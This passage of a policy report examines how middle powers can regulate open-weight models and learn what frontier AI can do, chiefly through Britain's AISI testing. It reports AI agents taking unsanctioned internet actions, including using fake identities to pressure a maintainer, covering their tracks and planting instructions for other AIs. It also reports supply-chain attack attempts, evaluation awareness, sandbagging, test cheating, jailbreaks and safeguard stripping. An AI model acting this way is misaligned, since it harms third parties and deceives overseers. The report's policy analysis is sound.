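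A model with systemic risk loses all these exemptions, however open its licence. Its provider has the same duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents as the provider of a closed model, so whether an open model's provider has these duties depends heavily on the compute threshold. That threshold may miss some capable models. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

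Newer Chinese models may well exceed the threshold, but a developer that trains efficiently can stay below it for longer than its models' abilities would suggest. If that developer's licence is also open enough, it doesn't even need a contact person in the EU. The Commission can designate such a model as carrying systemic risk, but it would first have to establish what the model can do.

### Who can a government still regulate?

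Most people who use an open-weight model depend on another company to store it, run it or build it into a product. The table shows what each type of company could do and whether the EU would treat it as the model's provider, with the duties that involves.

| Who | What it could do | Is it the model's provider under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Test, delay or withhold the model | Yes, unless it has clearly excluded the EU |
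| Hosting platform | Delete the file | Not merely for hosting it |
| Cloud company | Add filters or stop running the model | Probably not, if the developer has already released it in the EU |
| Company that modifies the model | Keep or strengthen the safeguards | Only if it changes the model significantly |
| Company that builds the model into a product | Add filters or choose another model | Only if the developer has clearly excluded the EU |
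| Public buyer | Refuse to use the model | No |

A developer can avoid the duties by clearly ruling out distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the European Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but it puts the duties on a company that may know little about how the developer trained the model. A cautious company would choose a different model, and that might be the rule's most useful effect.

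The rule on modification, with its threshold of a third of the original training compute, is less reassuring. Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have materially changed what open-weight models can do with far less. Removing a model's safeguards also takes very little compute. In 2023, researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The Commission calls its threshold indicative and says the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. The Commission could therefore still pursue a company that sold a dangerous modified version, though an anonymous hobbyist would be much harder to find.

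Hosting platforms can make a model less convenient to obtain. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, hosts are expected to act when they learn of illegal content. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner used that law to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google. An authority could try to report a model file on Hugging Face in the same way, but it would have to show that offering the file broke EU law. Users could also still find the file on a Chinese platform or a file-sharing network.

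Cloud companies are probably more useful to regulators. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so most businesses rent access to them. Amazon and Microsoft both began offering DeepSeek's R1 model within weeks of its release in January 2025, and both have European revenue to protect. A government could require cloud companies to filter dangerous requests to open models or to check who is renting enough computing power to retrain one. Such rules wouldn't stop a determined group with its own hardware, but they would cover most commercial use without the developer's cooperation.

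Public buyers can act fastest because they need no new law. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. Such bans mainly protect the government's own data, and they affect the developer only if enough other customers follow. A more targeted policy would let public services use an open model only if an approved company hosts it and an independent laboratory has tested that exact version.

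### Can middle powers reach Chinese developers?

The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so these limits matter more than they would if their developers had large European businesses. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is probably the easiest Chinese developer for Europe to reach. It has cloud data centres in Germany and sells goods to European consumers, so a fine or restriction could cost it money. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that it didn't operate in the country, though it later cooperated with South Korea's regulator.

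Some Chinese developers have made safety promises elsewhere, even though no leading one was among the Code's first signatories. Zhipu AI signed the commitments that governments obtained from developers at the 2024 Seoul summit. DeepSeek was among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic industry pledge that December. A foreign regulator can cite these promises when it asks a company for its test results but can't enforce them.

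Government tests have found weak safeguards in some of these models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

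CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which presented the findings as a success for American AI, and developers have released several generations of models since. A middle power should therefore run its own tests, and it doesn't need permission to test open-weight models. The second finding is arguably more important for policy. Someone planning an attack can remove the safeguards from any open model, so a high refusal rate offers limited protection. But a hospital or bank that builds an agent on an easily hijacked model exposes itself unintentionally, and its regulator can tell it to use a safer one.

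### Which release standards could a middle power enforce?

Proposals for publicly available models usually combine testing before release, gradual release, and safeguards that are hard to remove. These measures differ in how easily an outsider can check them and in what happens if a developer refuses to adopt them.

A proper test of an open-weight model covers the modified versions others could make from it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it performed worse than o3, a model the company already offered as a service. A middle power can check such a result more easily than a claim about a closed model, because it can download the same model and repeat the experiment, but only once the model is public. To check beforehand, officials would need early access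 from the developer, which they can realistically demand only from a company that wants to keep doing business in their country.

A staged release would give officials more time. The developer would first offer the model as a service, which it could still switch off, and publish the parameters only if no serious problem appeared. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. Compliance is easy to verify because the release dates are public. The duties the EU imposes on developers would already apply during the first stage, so the AI Office could examine the model before anyone could download it.

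A waiting period that applies only in Europe would achieve very little, since Europeans could download the model from a site abroad on the first day. It would also do little good if an equally capable model were already available. The standard would be most useful for a model that is clearly more dangerous than existing open models, and officials would need to compare the models to know whether it is.

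Safeguards that resist tampering are the hardest to specify. Training a finished model to refuse harmful requests is easy to undo. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations did this with material about biological weapons. Their models withstood further training on 300 million tokens of related text, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The models were also far smaller than frontier ones. The method would probably work less well for cyberattacks, because much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary programming.

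A regulator could make this measurable by requiring a model to withstand attempts to restore a dangerous ability using up to a stated amount of computing power. An independent laboratory could test the published file. One successful attack below the limit would prove a breach, but a failed attack would be only weak evidence of compliance, since someone might later find a better method. The model would therefore need regular retesting, and the requirement couldn't make up for a mistaken decision to publish.

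Any of these standards would bind Mistral, Meta and Alibaba more tightly than a developer with no European business. If the rules delayed the three companies' open models or made them less useful, some customers would switch to models whose developers had ignored the rules. A middle power could reduce the incentive to switch by applying the same tests to every open model that cloud companies and public bodies use, whoever made it. It would have to publish the results for each version, because a cloud company can't refuse a failed model unless it knows which version failed.

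## How do middle powers find out what frontier models can do?

Before a government can make a specific demand of a developer, it has to know things about the model that the developer may not have published. Officials can find out in four ways: testing the model with the developer's consent, using legal powers to get documents or access, collecting reports from companies and their staff when something goes wrong, or doing their own research, which can include intelligence work.

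| Channel | What it can reveal | Who can refuse | When the information arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | What an unreleased model can do with its safeguards off | The developer, sometimes at its home government's request | Often before release |
| Compulsory disclosure | The company's own tests, decisions and records | Nobody lawfully, if the law covers the model | Weeks or months after the request |
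| Incident reports and whistleblowers | What a model did, and what the company knew | A company that risks a fine, or an employee who stays silent | Days to months after the event |
| Own research and intelligence | What released models can do, above all open-weight ones | Nobody, if the model is downloadable | From the day of release |

Britain relies mainly on developers' consent to test their frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost certainly tested more of these models before release than any other middle power's institute, so its experience is the best guide to what voluntary testing can achieve.

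### What does AISI offer developers?

Britain set up AISI in November 2023. In 2025 the institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, about three times as many people as the EU's evaluation unit has now. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

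AISI can't compel a company to share a model, so it makes a separate agreement with each developer. Google DeepMind has promised it priority access. A partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI's risks. AISI also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

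Developers get free testing from people who may know things that private testers don't. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can draw on national security expertise. A company can also show AISI an embarrassing result without handing evidence to a regulator.

Some of this work involves companies' internal systems, which market-access rules barely cover. In July 2026, AISI described how its staff had attacked the monitors meant to catch dangerous behaviour by AI agents inside frontier companies. No middle power has obtained that kind of access by making it a condition of sale.

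### How does an evaluation work?

AISI focuses on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The developer gives it access, often to a version without the filters ordinary customers get. A filter that blocked a dangerous request would hide whether the model could have carried it out.

In cybersecurity, the testers start with short exercises. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Testers then move on to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes dozens of connected steps.

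Testers run each test several times, because a model may succeed once and then fail. They also cap the number of tokens the model can use, which limits how long it can keep trying. AISI has found that raising the cap changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress, so a tester on a tight budget can badly underestimate what a model can do.

Staff then examine the transcripts, partly with software. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score alone can be misleading. Finally, AISI discusses the findings with the developer, briefs the government and publishes part of what it learned.

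### What did AISI learn about Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected users. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had the model before the announcement (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each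 attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still making progress at that limit.

Mythos couldn't complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the model got stuck in ordinary IT systems before reaching the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack that equipment.

AISI tested a newer version in May. It solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower is more informative because it shows that the model can do the task.

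Real networks are harder to attack than either range. The ranges had no active defenders, lacked many common security tools and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

AISI also uses the tests to estimate how quickly models are improving. In November 2025, it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a report that takes five months to appear describes models about half as capable, on this measure, as the newest ones.

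Within days, British ministers cited AISI's tests of Mythos in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April (Jarvis, 2026, *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*). The law firm Wiggin quotes the letter's warning that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The government could thus tell companies to improve their defences while few people had the model. That is a benefit of early access, though it did not change what Anthropic did.

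### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they shut down all the related tests within an hour of the alert. AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) a week later.

The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent researched the people who maintained the open-source project and created fake identities to press one of them into accepting its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files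 to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so it took such actions in one of its 35 runs (3%), compared with nine of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5. These figures don't compare the models fairly. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. But AISI also saw such actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

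AISI had given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only a human's vigilance had prevented it. A government that tests models this way takes on some of the same risks as a developer. AISI had been slow to reconsider a set-up it had judged acceptable for weaker models.

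AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access. It said it was introducing monitoring that could block an agent during a test, and it planned an outside review by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In September, AISI published simulations that tested for similar behaviour. In them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than the company's earlier models did. A test like that is more useful to a regulator than the original accident because it can be repeated on each new model.

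### Have AISI's findings changed what developers do?

The best-documented changes are to safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that testers from AISI and its American counterpart had found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on many subjects. It said it had restructured its safeguards in response rather than only patching that technique. In the same week, OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes.

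Each company linked its changes to what the testers had found, which is fairly strong evidence that the testing caused them. But both companies had a reason to appear cooperative, and outsiders can't tell whether company staff would have found the same flaws a little later. Anthropic also credited the American institute, so it is unclear how much of the effect was due to Britain.

Citing a government report, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers may not have fixed all of them.

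There is much less evidence that AISI has influenced a release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from the start, and nothing public shows that AISI's results led it to do so. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model exceeded its permitted scope in independent tests, and OpenAI still released it. OpenAI added safeguards after rating the model "critical" for cybersecurity, but it attributed that rating to its own investigation. No developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because of something AISI found.

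Private advice may have had undisclosed effects. AISI could make these easier to see by publishing a dated record of each flaw once the developer has fixed it, as security researchers often do with software bugs. In October it also published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, which Daws (2026) describes as guidance in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. If developers adopt those practices, it will again be an open question whether they did so because of AISI.

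### What can go wrong with testing by consent?

In September 2026, the UK's AISI lost its early access to new models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them.

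Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested earlier models in the Mythos family before their release that year, so either the policy was newer than he suggested or it was applied unevenly.

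Washington withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. In the meantime, AISI could presumably have bought access to the public models like any other customer, but it could have tested them only after launch and with their filters on. Neither company had to break an agreement with Britain, because both had been giving AISI access voluntarily. They also had good reason to take the request seriously, since the US government had used export controls in June to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models.

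Relying on developers' consent can also affect what the public learns. AISI published results for five leading models in May 2024 without naming them, so readers could see the general state of the technology but not which company had a problem. It now routinely names models, but a developer that dislikes a report can share less next time, so AISI has reason to be careful about what it publishes even where no contract restricts it. Parliament has also had difficulty getting a meeting with AISI. In a September 2026 letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) told AISI's director that its request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

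Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In an experiment AISI reported in April, an agent inside a sandbox (a sealed test environment) identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together some of AISI's recent research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and should be read alongside evidence that the model recognises evaluations. After the July incident, AISI couldn't say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

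Deliberate underperformance would be worse for a tester, because it would make a dangerous model look weak. In a study published in December 2025, AISI had one team train models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Training a model on a single correct answer brought the hidden ability back, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too. Testers can use that method only if the developer lets them train the model, and most outsiders don't get that access.

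### Would legal powers give better access?

The EU can demand documents and evaluate models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with Washington's early access to models, which depends on a classified threshold. But it finds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because the office is a regulator. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the phrase.

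Voluntary testing has been faster so far. A ministerial letter included AISI's findings on Mythos eight days after Anthropic announced the model. The European Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by October and was still assessing their replies in early December. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI was measuring what a model could do, while the Commission wanted to know how two companies manage their risks.

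An outside tester can't answer that second question by running a model. When Anthropic looked for unsanctioned internet activity in its own cyber evaluations, it ran an automated scan of its transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found four incidents, all of which it already knew about. AISI had 122 runs to examine in its own case. Only the developer holds records on the scale of Anthropic's, and a government that wants to check them needs either a legal power or an unusually generous agreement with the developer.

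Britain could keep AISI as an adviser and give a separate regulator the power to demand evidence. Developers would then want to know what AISI passes on to the regulator. A law could let AISI keep its results confidential unless they reveal severe and immediate dangers, but those are the findings a company would most like to keep from a regulator.

### What do incidents and insiders add?

Incident reports show how models behave outside planned tests and sometimes reveal failures nobody thought to test for. Their weakness is that the company usually decides whether an event qualifies. AISI published its own account of the July incident a week after discovering it, but OpenAI failed to file the required report on the RubyGems incident.

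American rules may not help foreign governments much. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but the British or Japanese government will see a report made to the US government only if the US government shares it.

Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps, because a company can't refuse a disclosure it doesn't know about. The AI Office has a channel for them, but most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, where an employee who wrote to the office might have little protection. California's Senate Bill 53 protects staff who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators.

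### What can a government learn on its own?

Open-weight models are the easiest to study. AISI tested two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learns what the best closed model can do therefore has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar one. Middle powers with early access to closed models get the most warning, because the others learn about new capabilities later.

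Research of this kind can also test a proposed safeguard before a government requires it. In October, AISI examined open-weight models that work with proteins, whose developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. It found that the filtering worked but that further training could sometimes undo it.

Intelligence agencies can add information about attackers and how they use AI, and AISI already works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Spying on an American developer to learn about an unreleased model would be riskier. It might reveal more than any questionnaire, but if Washington found out, a middle power would probably lose its voluntary access and damage a security relationship that matters far more to it than that access.

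### What access do private evaluators get?

Developers also let private organisations test their models, and each developer sets its own terms. RUSI finds no shared understanding of how much access these evaluators need. Some security researchers don't know what kind of access a developer has given them or how much freedom they have to probe the model, which makes a reassuring result hard to interpret. RUSI expects the problem to grow, because evaluators will need more access to find jailbreaks in more sophisticated models.

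Private tests can still add to what AISI publishes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved sharply on offensive cyber tasks but solved none of the hardest ones. Private evaluators, like AISI, need the developer's goodwill, and Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it had allowed.

Middle powers benefit from what private evaluators publish, but they don't choose the questions those evaluators study. They could commission their own work from the same organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count one evaluator, Apollo Research, among the firms that grew up around AISI in Britain. Hiring a private firm wouldn't fully protect a middle power's access to frontier models from US restrictions. The US order in June barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models even if they worked for Anthropic, so a similar order would shut out a British evaluator's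 non-American staff.

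## What happens when governments share what they know about the risks?

Few middle powers can test a frontier model before its release, so most learn about new dangers from others. Governments can share testing methods, test results, or secret information restricted to a few trusted partners. They share methods fairly freely and publish some results, mostly on models already released. Early results on an unreleased model would be more useful to another government, but apart from joint testing by Britain and the United States, there is little public evidence that governments share them.

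| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Methods, and results of joint trials | Mostly public |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, with a panel that over 30 governments nominated | A review of published findings | Public |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies, through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Companies' accounts of how they manage risk | Public |
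| Joint cyber guidance | Security agencies from as many as 18 countries | Advice on building and running AI securely | Public |
| Intelligence partnerships | Close allies, such as Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States (the "Five Eyes") | Secrets about threats and attackers | Cleared officials |

### What does the network of institutes do?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the AI security institutes, or their nearest equivalents, of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China is not a member. Governments set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the UK government announced that members had renamed it and that Britain would coordinate it.

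Testers need common methods because small differences in how they run a test can change the result greatly, and a minister reading two reports on the same model could think they described different models. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a hacking task. An institute that allows one attempt would report a success rate of about 30%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success would report about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, if the attempts are independent.

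The network's joint tests have therefore focused more on methods than on particular models. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried out common tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. A later exercise used open-weight models from Google and Mistral in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the grading when one AI model graded another's answers. In 2025 they tested agents, but said their main aim was to learn how to run such tests. None of these exercises is publicly known to have involved an unreleased model.

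In July 2026, members of the network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul and completed a first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them adapt their prompts to each model if they want to find out the most it can do. It also advises them to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample.

The guide leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also gives no advice on interpreting results. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will now pay particular attention to agents. This summer's break-ins all involved agents, so the network's common methods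 lag behind the risks.

Several institutes also published papers. In its paper, France's institute advised testers with little money to first work out what decision a test could change, then start with light tests that show whether deeper testing is worthwhile. This is useful for a member such as Kenya, which can't repeat AISI's work but could run a cheap test on a model its hospitals plan to buy.

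The United States has strong influence over the network. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". American developers are probably more willing to accept methods that their government helped write. But a middle power can't count on the network to adopt a test that the US government dislikes.

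The EU's membership in the network creates a different problem because its representative, the AI Office, is a regulator. A company that confidentially shows AISI a weakness wouldn't want AISI to tell the AI Office about it. The network is therefore better suited to sharing methods than findings.

### What do the public reports add?

Britain convened more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 governments nominated its advisory panel, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. The experts review published research but don't test models or recommend policies. The report gives ministries without their own specialists a reliable summary, and it gives negotiators a common vocabulary. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), uses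 the report's division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

The report may have influenced rules too. Bengio also chaired the group that drafted the EU Code of Practice's measures for reducing risk, so some of the same evidence presumably informed both documents. It's hard to separate the report's influence from his own.

The Hiroshima framework collects information from companies. The G7 group of large rich democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and in 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies decide how much detail to give, and nobody checks their answers. Developers can probably reuse much of what they prepare for the EU or California, so taking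 part takes little extra work, but governments learn little they couldn't read elsewhere.

Cyber agencies have reached wider agreement. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain and the United States, endorsed guidelines for secure AI development, which include protecting models from theft and testing their security before release. Practices at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI resemble the guidelines, but this is weak evidence that the guidelines changed anything, because all three companies contributed to the text.

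### Does the information change what developers do?

The best-documented changes, such as those Anthropic made to its safeguards in 2025, came after institutes shared their findings directly with the developer. Shared information could also affect developers indirectly, through regulators, customers, other states or the developer's home government, but there is less evidence for these routes.

A regulator could turn an agreed test into an expected standard. The EU's Code of Practice, as NAAIMES notes, requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the test is sound), external validity (its result holds in real conditions) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). If ten governments agree on how to meet these requirements, the AI Office can more easily tell a developer that its own tests fall short. There is no public case of this yet. The guide is only a few months old and is written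 for outside evaluators, whose methods a frontier developer may already have surpassed.

Public findings have affected at least one kind of customer, governments themselves. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices after advice from its security agencies, and Taiwan and several South Korean ministries imposed restrictions within the same two weeks. There is no public evidence that these restrictions led DeepSeek to change its models, or that investors have withdrawn money from any developer because of a government's safety findings.

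Early warning can help a state prepare even if the developer does nothing. In April, when few people had access to Claude Mythos, British ministers used AISI's tests of the model to prepare. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter AISI had just sent him about companies using AI to build their next models, according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The same day, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

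Both of those warnings stayed within one country until the government published them. There is no public example of a middle power privately warning another about a particular unreleased model. An ally that relies on Washington for early warning may have to wait its turn, as AISI did for new models in September.

Evidence from abroad could also change minds in Washington or Beijing, but there is no documented case of that either. In September the American government proposed an AI alert system to China, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed their break-ins over the summer and AISI published an account of its own incident in August. The timing suggests that AISI's account may have added to the pressure, though no official has said so. The companies had published most of the evidence themselves, and prominent Americans were calling for stricter rules by then.

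### Why do governments hold information back?

Much of what a regulator learns about a model belongs to the company. The AI Act requires officials to keep providers' trade secrets confidential, and Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. So the AI Office couldn't simply forward a developer's model report to London or Tokyo. Tran criticises the same article for not defining the phrase "strictly necessary", which it relies on, and argues that companies can block access or delay enforcement by claiming trade secrets with little proof.

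Middle powers could reduce this problem with fairly little effort by negotiating confidentiality arrangements before anyone needs them. A developer could also agree in advance that a report it writes for one government may go to a named list of others, so that it doesn't have to answer the same questions several times.

State secrets are harder to share. An agency that receives intelligence normally can't pass it on unless the country that supplied it agrees. Britain could therefore learn of a danger from an American source and be unable to warn Japan or raise it with the developer. The other Five Eyes members also depend heavily on American intelligence, which Washington can withhold. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. A government that relied on American intelligence for its knowledge of frontier models would hesitate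 to use that knowledge in a case against an American company.

Publishing the details of a weakness can also help attackers. For the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for "selective disclosure", which meant being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods but withholding data sets on weapons or cyberattacks and details of jailbreaks. Publishing a test's questions can also spoil it, because developers may train later models on them, even by accident.

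Institutes can wait to publish a jailbreak until the developer has fixed the weakness, but in an open-weight model it may never be fixed. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and testers would then have to warn every company before publishing. Such a jailbreak is one finding that the network's members could share with little risk to anybody, if they agreed on who would contact each company.

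### Can middle powers prepare for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about cooperation in normal times. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement, China can't accept outsiders inspecting its models' parameters and training, and middle powers worry more about access to AI than about strict rules. They expect rapid progress only after a serious crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or a system that escapes human control. Governments should therefore write agreements now and keep them ready.

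Other fields offer some support for this idea. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigerators, by adopting an American-led draft that had existed for years. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued the year before.

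An agreement of this kind for AI would have a fixed core, including the main obligations and how states would carry them out, plus optional parts to suit the crisis. Chatham House also recommends agreeing on "red lines" that would trigger particular steps, setting up back-channels between decision-makers, and running exercises. AI security institutes would have formal duties in a crisis, and experts from allied institutes would form rapid-response teams, most likely within the existing network.

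Middle powers could do most of this without permission from Washington or Beijing. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Japanese hospital's computers, Japan's institute could ask AISI and the AI Office within hours whether they had seen similar behaviour, and all three could put the same questions to the developer. In July, by contrast, the EU seems to have learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

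The developer would still have the records of what its agent did. Chatham House recognises this and asks companies to expand their emergency channels with governments, but a company could decline. The AI Office is in the best position to insist, since providers of systemic-risk models must already report serious incidents to it. Sharing a European incident report with Japan or Canada under a confidentiality arrangement would be more useful than another set of principles.

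A crisis might also produce a bad agreement or none. Wilkinson and colleagues call the response to COVID-19 disjointed, and Chatham House notes that disputes over the virus's origin deepened political divisions. The cause of an AI accident could be as hard to trace, particularly if it involved a modified open-weight model. An allied team that had already practised examining logs and comparing evidence would be more likely to produce an account that other governments believed.

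### Could a middle power verify rivals' promises?

Tran proposes a more ambitious role, in which a technically capable country on good terms with both the United States and China could run procedures such as audits and certification for AI. Trust has to rest on such procedures because the two powers can't reliably check each other's claims about AI, and even developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines after trials without a complete account of how the drugs act on the body.

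Tran's three case studies support a more modest claim, that middle powers can gain time or influence how others discuss AI. South Korea obtained temporary American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their chip factories in China. Singapore wrote an AI governance framework that industry groups adopted as a template. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to move the AI debate towards development. None of the three countries verified anything for the United States or China.

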